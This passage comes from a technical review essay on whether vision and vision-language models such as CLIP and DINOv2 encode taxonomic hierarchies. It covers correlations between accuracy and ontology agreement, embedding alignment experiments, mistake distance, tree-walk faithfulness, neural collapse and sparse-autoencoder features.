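The supplement to the 2026 study repeats the pooled test with cluster consistency, the score that depends on the names of the inner nodes. Accuracy correlates with cluster consistency at −0.46 for SUMO and −0.32 for OpenCyc, but at +0.39 for YAGO 3. By the study's own test, the positive correlation is as significant as the negative ones. For the same runs on YAGO 3, accuracy therefore correlates negatively with the score used in the original test and positively with cluster consistency.

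The supplement justifies reporting a single score in the main paper by noting that its two local scores correlate at 0.86 on SUMO. They cannot agree that closely on YAGO 3. If two quantities correlate with a third at 0.39 and −0.30, their correlation with each other can be at most

0.39 × (−0.30) + √((1 − 0.39²)(1 − 0.30²)) ≈ 0.76.

The study also compares image and text embeddings from the same models. Image embeddings are about 22 percentage points more accurate, while text embeddings give trees that score 0.015 higher on average. Because the models are the same, this looks more like a real trade-off, though most of the accuracy gap comes from the bird dataset, and the gap is only about seven points on the other three. The text embeddings also include WordNet definitions, which often name a broader class, and this gives their trees an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

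Adding text embeddings to the image embeddings is a better test of whether accuracy and plausibility compete. If they did, it should raise one and lower the other.

| Dataset | Accuracy, images → both | YAGO 3 score, images → both |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% → 88.6% | 0.708 → 0.709 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66% → 68% | 0.713 → 0.752 |
| ImageNet | 68.5% → 71.4% | 0.775 → 0.797 |
| CUB | 75.4% → 68.5% | 0.871 → 0.910 |

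Agreement with the ontology and accuracy both rose on three of the four datasets. On the bird dataset, agreement rose but accuracy fell, and text embeddings alone are close to useless for recognising species there.

### Moving embeddings towards SUMO

A correlation cannot show the effect of deliberately changing a model's hierarchy. Schwalbe and colleagues made such a change by moving the CIFAR-10 embeddings of four models towards the closest valid SUMO trees.

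The first step is to decide how far apart any two pictures should be. For pictures x and x′ of classes C and C′, the target distance is

target(x, x′) = 2 d(x, x′) + t(C, C′) − 2 d(C, C′),

where d(x, x′) is the cosine distance between the pictures and d(C, C′) the distance between the class averages. The term t(C, C′) is the number of steps between the classes in the target tree, rescaled so that its largest value equals the largest distance between class averages. The formula thus keeps the differences between individual pictures, takes out most of the old distance between the classes and puts the distance in the tree in its place.

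The second step uses UMAP, which normally draws flat maps of high-dimensional data by moving points until the right ones are close together. Here it moves the points for 2,500 training pictures within the original space. A small neural network with two hidden layers then learns to reproduce these moves, so that the transformation also works for new pictures.

With the SUMO targets, the models' trees became 11% to 29% closer to the target trees, measured by path distances. For ViT-L/14@336, the largest version of CLIP, accuracy in matching each picture to the nearest class average fell from 0.958 to 0.842. Accuracy with class embeddings from text fell further, from 0.946 to 0.730.

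These figures alone suggest that a model has to give up accuracy to follow SUMO. The researchers also ran the same procedure with two other kinds of target: the model's own tree with two classes swapped at random, and the tree from the model's text encoder. The table shows accuracy with class averages and, in brackets, the change in distance to the target.

| Model | Before | SUMO tree | Two classes swapped | Text encoder's tree |
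|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 0.80 | 0.68 (−21%) | 0.70 (−41%) | 0.67 (−28%) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336 | 0.96 | 0.84 (−27%) | 0.86 (−15%) | 0.87 (−22%) |
| FLAVA | 0.92 | 0.78 (−29%) | 0.79 (−27%) | 0.81 (−87%) |
| SigLIP 224 | 0.93 | 0.82 (−11%) | 0.84 (−28%) | 0.82 (+6%) |

An arbitrary swap with no basis in any ontology lowers accuracy nearly as much as the SUMO tree does, with a difference of at most two percentage points for any model. The loss also has little to do with how well the procedure works. FLAVA moved 87% closer to its text encoder's tree and SigLIP moved slightly away from its own target, yet both lost 11 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the transformation, whatever the target.

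One possible cause is the formula for the target distances. Suppose two pictures of cats are 0.25 apart, a cat and a truck are 0.73 apart, and the averages of *cat* and *truck* are 0.64 apart, the largest distance between any two classes. If these two classes are also furthest apart in the tree, the target for the two cats is 2 × 0.25 = 0.50, and the target for the cat and the truck is 2 × 0.73 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.64 = 0.82. The truck was originally almost three times as far from the cat as the other cat was, but with these targets it is less than twice as far, so the classes are harder to separate.

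Accuracy fell less when the researchers replaced the network with a linear map. SigLIP came equally close to its SUMO trees, with an accuracy of 0.85 instead of 0.82. CLIP's accuracy was 0.87 instead of 0.84, but its distance improved slightly less. The linear map was worse in most cases when the class embeddings came from text, though. Running the procedure with each model's own unaltered tree as the target could show how much the procedure itself reduces accuracy, but the study does not report such a run.

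### Training with a taxonomy

Other methods give mixed results. *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?* reports the best evidence that accuracy and agreement with an ontology can conflict. It starts from the features of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and measures how near the top of the search results the right birds appear. One system that learned a hierarchy without being given the taxonomy raised precision for birds of the same species from 0.66 to 0.76, but its precision for birds of the same family and a different genus fell from 0.40 to 0.17. Training on the taxonomy instead raised the same-family precision to 0.56 but made the search for the exact species worse. These systems differ in more than their use of the taxonomy, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

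Shi and colleagues used WordNet to retrain the last layer of six trained image networks, leaving the other layers unchanged. Ordinary training gives a network credit only for the right class, but theirs also gave some credit for classes close to it in WordNet. They then averaged the new layer's weights with those of an ordinarily trained one. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same or rose by up to 0.3 percentage points, and on four collections of unusual pictures it rose by between 0.1 and 6 points. Pushing ResNet-18 harder towards WordNet lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, but by only 1.4 points.

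This result does not directly contradict the alignment experiment. The networks stayed fixed, so a tree built from class averages of their image embeddings would be the same before and after. Only a tree built from the last layer's weights, as in the work of Wan and colleagues, could change.

Shi and colleagues also put the taxonomy into CLIP's prompts, which helps to explain a puzzling result from the 2024 pilot by Keser and colleagues, in which adding the names of the parent classes roughly halved CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10. In their later test, Shi and colleagues used a version of CLIP on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in unusual positions and places.

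| Prompt for *dalmatian* | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 58.9% | 39.4% |
| Names in a list: dalmatian, dog, animal | 38.1% | 14.8% |
| "Which is a type of", with the right parents | 62.6% | 43.1% |
| "Which is a type of", with random parents | 48.3% | 32.9% |

Adding a bare list of parent classes to the prompt greatly reduced accuracy here too, but putting the same parents in a sentence improved it. The model can evidently use the taxonomy when the wording states the relation, so the pilot's low accuracies were probably due more to the form of its prompts than to CLIP's hierarchy.

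### Mistake distance and shifted images

Shi and colleagues compared the mistakes of 75 models, of which 36 were ordinary classifiers and 39 were vision-language models. By 2024, researchers knew that models trained with captions often beat ordinary classifiers on unusual pictures, even when they were less accurate on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues looked for a measure that would work for both kinds of model.

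The distance in WordNet between a wrong answer and the right one depends on the number of classes under their lowest common ancestor. If m of ImageNet's 1,000 classes lie below it, their formula comes to

mistake distance = log₂ m.

A mistake within a group of eight classes has a distance of 3, and one within a group of 512 has a distance of 9. The average covers only the pictures that a model gets wrong. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 73.3% and an average mistake distance of 6.54, while CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder had 57.9% and 6.33. These distances correspond to groups of about 93 and 80 classes. CLIP's mistakes were slightly milder, and it also did better on ObjectNet, scoring 39.8% to ResNet-50's 31.6%.

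The table shows the absolute correlation between three measures taken on ImageNet and accuracy on five other collections. The last column replaces WordNet with 75 hierarchies, each clustered from one model's image features, and gives the average correlation over all 75.

| Collection | ImageNet accuracy | Mistake distance in WordNet | Mistake distance in learned hierarchies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
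| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| ObjectNet | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

WordNet did better than the learned hierarchies on every collection except ImageNet-v2, the one that closely resembles ImageNet.

These correlations also pool two groups of models that differ, just as the 156 runs pool four datasets. Within each group, ordinary accuracy correlated about as strongly as mistake distance did. Among the vision-language models, both accuracy and mistake distance on ImageNet correlated with accuracy on ObjectNet at 0.97. For ImageNet-Sketch, the figures were 0.93 for accuracy and 0.92 for mistake distance. Mistake distance was clearly ahead only on ImageNet-A, at 0.83 against 0.76. It is thus mainly useful for placing both kinds of model on a single trend line, and adds little for a developer choosing among versions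 of CLIP.

Separating vision-language models from the others also reverses the apparent trade-off. Across all 75 models, ImageNet accuracy was only weakly related to mistake distance (a correlation of 0.42). Within each group, more accurate models almost always made milder mistakes, with correlations of 0.97 for vision-language models and 0.99 for the others.

Something other than the hierarchy may explain the difference between the groups. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranked many models by their accuracy on shifted images, and vision-language models took 14 of the first 15 places. The best one reached 0.87, while the best self-supervised model trained on a similarly large dataset reached 0.79, so the amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Training with language could make mistakes milder and also improve results on unusual pictures, without either effect causing the other. *Beyond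 Accuracy* also traced several contradictions with earlier studies to the small number of models those studies had used, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from 13 averages.

### Why milder mistakes do not imply a better tree

Mistake distance depends on a model's answers to particular pictures, whereas the hierarchical consistency score depends only on where the class embeddings lie. If a model confused cats only with dogs, its mistakes would all be mild, but its tree would still be wrong one level up if it placed the pair closer to trucks than to horses. Shi and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a model built to always choose the closest wrong class, which would have a low mistake distance and an accuracy of zero.

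Because average severity leaves out correct answers, a model can also look worse after improving. If it stops making its mildest mistakes, the remaining ones are more severe on average. A small example comes from *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025), which tested prompts written with the help of a class hierarchy. One variant had an accuracy of 90.81% and an average severity of 2.45, and another had 91.39% and 2.51. If correct answers count as zero, the second variant has the lower average severity, 0.22 against 0.23.

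The hierarchies learned in the 2024 study are not quite trees either. The researchers clustered the classes separately at each level, into 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 clusters. Two classes can therefore share a small cluster but belong to different larger ones, which cannot happen in a tree built by merging clusters.

Shi and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-18 using each of the 75 learned hierarchies in place of WordNet. Hierarchies from models with milder mistakes tended to produce better classifiers, with a correlation of 0.74 on ImageNet-R but only 0.24 on ObjectNet. This suggests that models with milder mistakes also arrange their class averages more usefully. It doesn't establish whether those arrangements agree better with an ontology, which could be tested by scoring the 75 hierarchies directly against WordNet.

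### Newer models

The ontology comparison covered 13 models from families that appeared between 2021 and 2023. Nobody seems to have repeated it with other models, and scores against SUMO, OpenCyc or YAGO for later encoders are hard to find. The closest results come from *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026), which measured how well clusters of animal pictures match the animals' labels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DINOv3 reached 0.96, DINOv2 0.90, CLIP 0.71 and SigLIP 0.68. These scores don't measure how the clusters are nested, so DINOv3 could cluster the animals well and still produce an odd hierarchy.

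Designing a model to represent hierarchies does not guarantee that it will learn one either. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, examined seven published vision-language models that use curved, "hyperbolic" space so that general concepts can lie near the centre and specific ones further out. The models hardly used the curvature, and the tests found no usable hierarchy of this kind. Retraining the models with looser limits on the curvature slightly raised or lowered their accuracy and retrieval scores, but the tests for hierarchy still came out negative. It was therefore impossible to tell from those scores whether the intended mechanism worked.

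If the true correlation between accuracy and agreement with SUMO were 0.36, as in the 13 averages, a study would need about 58 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. The 75 models from 2024 would be enough if they were all scored on the same datasets and compared within each dataset.

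## Whether the extracted tree describes the model

Agglomerative clustering returns a tree for any set of points. A thousand random vectors produce a tree with 999 inner nodes, just as ImageNet's thousand classes do, so the tree alone is no evidence that the model has a hierarchy. The evidence needed depends on the claim. The weakest claim is that an observer can recover a taxonomy from the geometry of the embeddings. A stronger claim is that the model uses this taxonomy when it processes images. A separate claim is that the model can state the taxonomy, for instance by answering that a cat is an animal.

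### Classifying pictures by walking down the tree

Schwalbe and colleagues test their trees with the walk from the pilot, which starts each picture at the root and repeatedly moves it to the nearer child until it reaches a leaf. Faithfulness is the accuracy of this walk divided by the accuracy of picking the nearest class directly. The table gives averages over the 13 models and the three kinds of class vector. The last column gives the average share of the path to the right class that a walk completes.

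| Dataset | Direct accuracy | Accuracy of the walk | Faithfulness | Share of path completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 82% | 94% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63% | 35% | 55% | 59% |
| CUB | 49% | 22% | 37% | 36% |
| ImageNet | 68% | 18% | 26% | 39% |

Part of the decline comes from the depth of the trees, because a walk can't recover from a wrong turn. The deepest branch has about 6 levels on CIFAR-10, 21 on CIFAR-100, 25 on CUB and 51 on ImageNet. If every turn were right 97% of the time, 83% of pictures would still be on the correct path after 6 turns, 53% after 21 and 21% after 51. Most ImageNet classes lie above the deepest level and so need fewer turns, which means the real accuracy per turn must be below 97%.

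Schwalbe and colleagues had hoped that most wrong turns would occur near the leaves, where they do little harm. The last column shows that many occur much earlier on the larger datasets, and the researchers conclude that the walk is not faithful to the direct comparison on those datasets. They suggest that the pictures of a class may be scattered, overlap with those of other classes or form several clusters. Sibling groups may also differ in width, so that a class at the edge of its own group lies nearer to the average of the neighbouring group.

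Some of these errors come from the walk itself. Suppose a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the text for its own class, which is a leaf, and 0.25 with each of the two classes that form the neighbouring group. Direct comparison picks the right class. But if those two classes have a similarity of 0.5 with each other, their average has a length of only √((1 + 0.5)/2) = 0.87. Cosine similarity divides by that length, so the picture's similarity to the group is 0.25/0.87 = 0.29, and the walk chooses the wrong branch. Varied groups have shorter averages, so the walk tends to send them pictures that belong elsewhere.

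This effect should be worst when a picture is almost equally similar to all classes, which may help explain the poor results of trees built from text.

| Faithfulness | Trees from images | From both | From text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 98% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61% | 66% | 36% |
| CUB | 56% | 31% | 25% |
| ImageNet | 38% | 34% | 6% |

On ImageNet, text embeddings classify 63% of pictures correctly when compared directly, but only 3% when used to walk down the tree. The model's text embeddings for these classes are clearly usable, so the walk fails because the averages higher in the tree don't lead to the right class.

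The ratio compares only the accuracies of the two methods. If each method classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly, the ratio is a perfect 1, even though they may both be right on only 60. Keser and colleagues note this problem in their pilot and recommend comparing the predictions directly. A flat tree with every class directly under the root would also get a perfect ratio, despite containing no hierarchy.

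The test mainly lacks a control. One could shuffle the classes among the leaves, recompute the averages and repeat the walk. If the shuffled trees kept nearly as much accuracy, we could learn little about the grouping from the 94% on CIFAR-10. Schwalbe and colleagues don't report such a run. Over the 156 runs, they found that more faithful trees agree less with the ontologies, with correlations of −0.63 for SUMO, −0.18 for OpenCyc and −0.61 for YAGO 3. Like the correlations with accuracy, these pool four datasets, so they don't show that a faithful tree has to be implausible.

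### Stopping before the leaf

A walk can stop before it reaches a leaf. Schwalbe and colleagues give each node a threshold, set so that only 1% of the similarities observed on training pictures fall below it. If the picture's similarity to the nearer child is below the threshold, the walk stops and returns the current group. A picture of a coach, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, could then end at *vehicle* instead of *horse*.

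To measure the benefit, the researchers find the node where the full walk leaves the path to the right class and count the steps from there to the final answer. The table gives the normalised distances, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Image trees, full walk → early stop | Text trees, full walk → early stop |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.060 → 0.069 | 0.090 → 0.086 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.198 → 0.190 | 0.176 → 0.131 |
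| CUB | 0.199 → 0.170 | 0.049 → 0.014 |
| ImageNet | 0.227 → 0.178 | 0.104 → 0.035 |

Early stopping helps on the three larger datasets. But the best value in the table, 0.014, is for text trees on CUB, where the full walk reaches the right bird for only 1% of pictures. A walk that goes wrong near the top and stops immediately gets an excellent distance, even though its result gives the user almost no information.

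Early stopping also brings no gain when distance is measured in SUMO instead of in the model's tree. The average number of steps to the right class rises from 1.00 to 1.13 on CIFAR-10, from 4.2 to 4.3 on CIFAR-100 and from 4.0 to 4.4 on ImageNet. Schwalbe and colleagues consider these differences insignificant. But if the inner nodes matched human classes well, one would hope that stopping at the right group would reduce the distance in SUMO too.

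### Different settings, different trees

The same model's vectors can yield different trees under different linkage rules. In an invented example, cat and dog are 0.10 apart, dog and horse 0.11, and horse and deer 0.12. The other distances are sums along this chain, so cat and horse are 0.21 apart. Every linkage rule merges cat and dog first. Single linkage then adds horse at 0.11 and deer at 0.12, which gives (((cat, dog), horse), deer). Average linkage puts horse at 0.16 from the cat-dog pair, so it merges horse with deer next and gives ((cat, dog), (horse, deer)). Only the second tree separates pets from hoofed animals.

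In the pilot, Keser and colleagues compared three distances and four linkage rules. They preferred Manhattan distance with complete linkage because those trees classified CIFAR-10 pictures best, but they did not cross-validate this choice and describe the results as a guide for further work. The 2026 study switched to cosine distance and average linkage. CLIP's training supports the change of distance but not the change of linkage, because training never compares groups of classes.

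The extracted tree also depends on the input. When Keser and colleagues built trees from a few pictures per class, the accuracy of the walk for ViT-L/14 was 0.64 with one picture, 0.76 with five and 0.80 with ten, compared with 0.92 for text. They also contrast a sensible tree from ViT-L/14 with an odd one from ResNet-50, which tests for "vehicle" and then for "meat". However, they used the prompt "a photo of a" for the sensible tree and bare class names for the odd one, so the odd tree may result as much from the prompt as from the network.

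Thousands of pictures make the averages more stable. Schwalbe and colleagues say that the largest change they observed was a swap between the nearest and second-nearest sibling. This suggests that the choice of pictures has little effect, but it doesn't show how much the 2026 trees would change under another linkage rule. Counting the triplets of classes that keep the same odd one out under both rules would measure this directly. There would be stronger reason to attribute groups to the model if they appeared under every reasonable setting.

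### Two encoders and two trees

Either encoder of a vision-language model can supply the class vectors, and the two would produce identical trees if their vectors were identical for every class. Schwalbe and colleagues compared the two trees from each model and found average normalised edit distances ranging from 0.56 for SigLIP 384 to 0.65 for CLIP RN50x16. Random binary trees are about 0.5 apart, so by this measure the two trees from a model are no more similar than random ones.

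Distances above the random level are suspicious, though, because two unrelated trees should be only about as far apart as random ones. One possible reason is that the constrained edit distance depends on how deep and unbalanced the trees are, and the random trees may have been more balanced than the models' trees. Shuffling the leaf labels of the actual trees would give a fairer baseline. Without that baseline, the figures show a large disagreement but not its exact size.

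CLIP's training makes such a disagreement possible because it compares pictures only with captions. The distances between cat and dog captions, and between cat and dog pictures, affect the training only indirectly.

Text trees score only 0.015 higher on hierarchical consistency than image trees, so two trees can differ almost completely in edit distance and still score nearly the same against an ontology. This is less surprising given how high random trees score. But because the trees differ so much, "the model's hierarchy" is ambiguous. It could mean the hierarchy of the model's text embeddings for a given prompt, of its image embeddings for a given set of pictures, or of their average. Any description of a grouping should specify which hierarchy it comes from.

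### How word statistics can produce a hierarchy

The hierarchy of the text embeddings may also say more about language than about the model. Nava and Wyart trace hierarchical geometry in language models to how often words occur near each other. Their starting point is the statistic

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur close together and P_i is the overall frequency of word i. M is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that meet three times as often. The researchers find that M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. Simple word embeddings such as word2vec are essentially built from the leading eigenvectors of the table of these values, that is, from the main patterns in which the words vary.

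A small example shows how a hierarchy follows. Let cat and dog have a value of 0.6, car and truck also 0.6, every mixed pair 0.2, and each word 1 with itself. The table has these eigenvectors:

| Pattern over cat, dog, car, truck | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

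The words cat, dog, car and truck all share one pattern. Of the remaining patterns, the strongest separates animals from vehicles, and the weaker ones separate cat from dog and car from truck. Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from broad splits to fine ones, holds for complete binary trees of any depth if M is positive and falls with distance.

Nava and Wyart then sampled 15-word binary trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each top word, and compared the predicted patterns with real embeddings. Both word2vec and the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B matched the predictions much better than a baseline with shuffled words. Word2vec is a very simple model, so this kind of hierarchy can arise without a special mechanism for it. They write that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it."

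They excluded words with several meanings from their candidates and did not test vision-language models. The idea is therefore only a hypothesis for CLIP's text encoder, but a plausible one, since captions about cats and dogs share many words. If the hypothesis is true, the geometry would contain a taxonomy, but that would not be evidence that the model uses it to recognise anything.

### When class averages become equidistant

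Image classifiers have a different problem. If training continues long after a network has learned its training pictures, the embeddings of each class can shrink towards their average while the averages move equally far apart. This is called neural collapse. Measured from their common centre, any two of K class averages then have a cosine similarity of

−1 / (K − 1),

which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for a thousand. When the collapse is complete, cat is exactly as far from dog as from truck. Every possible merge is a tie, and the software picks one by an arbitrary rule.

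Real networks stop short of this, so small differences remain and determine the whole tree. Suppose that, in a set of ten classes, cat and dog are 1.110 apart, car and truck 1.111, and each animal-vehicle pair 1.112. Clustering groups these four classes the same way it would if the distances were 0.10, 0.11 and 0.60. The two trees differ only in their merge heights, so they look identical when drawn without them.

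The trees of Wan and colleagues are the most likely to be affected by collapse, because they are built from the weights of trained classifiers. CLIP, which learns from captions instead of a fixed list of classes, is less likely to collapse fully. The ImageNet classifier that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested is consistent with collapse, since it separated categories well but arranged them hardly better than chance.

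Ordinary Euclidean comparisons can also miss conflicts with an ontology, according to 2026 work on "concept frustration". Switching to cosine distance would not be enough to solve this. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank all pairs in the same order.

### Similarity during training

Small differences between classes are not necessarily noise. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2026) followed six networks through 400 rounds of training on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. At each stage, they computed the cosine similarity between the final-layer weights of every pair of classes and compared these similarities with those from WordNet.

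Most of the agreement with WordNet appeared within about the first 25 rounds of training, while accuracy kept improving substantially for 50 to 100 rounds. After five rounds, the table for ResNet18 already showed two large blocks, animals and artefacts. The transformer SwinV2 formed these blocks more slowly. Later, the networks pushed similar classes apart, and in most of them the average similarity between classes fell towards 0, the direction that neural collapse predicts. Agreement with WordNet dipped only slightly and then held steady, so the remaining differences still carried taxonomic information.

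The absolute level of agreement is harder to interpret and less informative than its rise during training. Filus and Żarski scale both tables to values between 0 and 1 and take the cosine similarity between them, so two unrelated tables with values spread evenly over that range would score about 0.75. The researchers found similar trends with other measures.

The networks' mistakes changed too. Early on, the networks often confused unrelated classes, but later they mostly confused related ones. The semantic closeness of the mistakes settled at around 0.75, on a scale where a random wrong answer would score about 0.5 and the closest wrong class about 1. This links the arrangement of the weights to the networks' behaviour, which a clustered tree alone cannot do. But it does not show that the networks apply broad categories, because two classes with similar weights will be confused whether or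 not anything in the network represents the group they both belong to.

### Features that respond to whole groups

Sparse autoencoders look for such group representations directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's embedding x from a long list of features z, most of which are zero for any one picture. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖z‖₁,

where x̂ is the rebuilt embedding and the second term penalises active features. Each feature then tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, with 12,288 features per layer. DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels, so it never received the names of the classes.

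The ImageNet classes that activate a feature have a lowest common ancestor in WordNet. The feature's coverage is the share of the ImageNet classes below that ancestor that activate it. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to a mixture of unrelated ones. One exception responded to seven bird species and had a coverage of 0.119, since ImageNet has about 59 kinds of bird. Layer 36 had 90 features that responded to two or more classes and had a coverage of exactly 1, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

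Ninety is under 1% of the features, but more than chance would produce. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 500 pairs of classes can each make up a complete group, out of 499,500 possible pairs. If all 12,288 features responded to random pairs, only about 12 would have full coverage, and larger random sets would have it even less often. The paper's discussion says early layers align more strongly with the taxonomy, but the results show the opposite.

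This is better evidence of a taxonomy in the geometry than a clustered tree is, because nothing in the method forces features to form nested groups. A feature for whales may still respond to a shape and a stretch of sea. It is also unclear whether DINOv2 uses the feature. One could switch it off and see whether the model starts to confuse whales with other animals. Olson and colleagues suggest such interventions for future research.

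### Pictures that depend on the same weights

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, come closer to the question of use by changing the network's weights. They made thousands of slightly altered versions of the classifier Inception-v1, chosen so that its overall performance stayed good, and recorded the loss on each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The loss kernel is the covariance

K(z, z′) = Cov[loss(z), loss(z′)]

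over these versions. If two pictures become harder and easier together, they probably depend on the same parts of the network. As a check, the researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition and division, and the kernel separated the two tasks.

For Inception-v1, the 30 pictures most strongly correlated with each picture, excluding those with the same label, shared WordNet ancestors with it more often than chance would predict, especially at middle levels of the hierarchy. Animals and things formed separate regions, with fruit and vegetables in between. The broad division appeared earlier in training than the fine ones, as in the networks of Filus and Żarski. This analysis did not cluster class averages, so it avoids the problems of neural collapse and linkage rules.

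The method's results are sensitive to a parameter that controls how close the altered networks stay to the original. Neighbours match by WordNet category when the networks stay close, but by colour when they may move further away. Adam and colleagues excluded pairs of pictures with the same label because they found that such pairs can correlate even in an untrained network. They describe their results as correlation, not causation. Shared dependence on weights shows that the network processes related animals in similar ways, but it could do so without first recognising that a picture shows an animal.

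### Probing for a given hierarchy and asking about it

A clustered tree shows only the grouping that most affects the distances between embeddings. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions and can encode other groupings too. Even if a model groups frogs with horses because of their backgrounds, its embeddings may still contain a direction that separates amphibians from mammals. Probes start from a given hierarchy and test whether the embeddings encode it. For example, Alper and Averbuch-Elor test whether CLIP-like models reflect the order of texts from general to specific. Nava and Wyart also cite studies in which a linear map applied to a language model's internal values recovers distances in WordNet.

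A positive result supports the claim that the geometry encodes that taxonomy, even where the clustered tree looks wrong. However, the researcher has to choose the taxonomy in advance. A flexible probe with enough training examples may also learn part of the taxonomy from those examples rather than from the geometry, so it should be compared with one trained on shuffled classes.

The prompts of Shi and colleagues test more directly whether CLIP uses a hierarchy. Its accuracy rose when the prompt named the correct parent classes in a full sentence and fell when it named random ones, so CLIP can use taxonomic information that a prompt supplies. This does not imply that it uses a hierarchy when the prompt is only "a photo of a dalmatian".

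CLIP produces vectors, not sentences, so it cannot answer questions. For models that can, *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* compares language models with versions of the same models trained further on images and text. Both were given text-only questions that require taxonomic knowledge, such as a question about an animal when the description mentions a dog. The versions trained with images often answered better, but further tests found no significant difference in the taxonomic knowledge itself, only in how the models represented questions that depended on it.

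Even in language tasks, a model can thus correctly classify a dog as an animal but fail to use that fact when a task requires it. The taxonomy a model gives in text can differ even more from its image tree. A model may correctly classify a whale as a mammal in text while its image encoder places whales next to sharks, and neither result would show that the other was measured wrongly.
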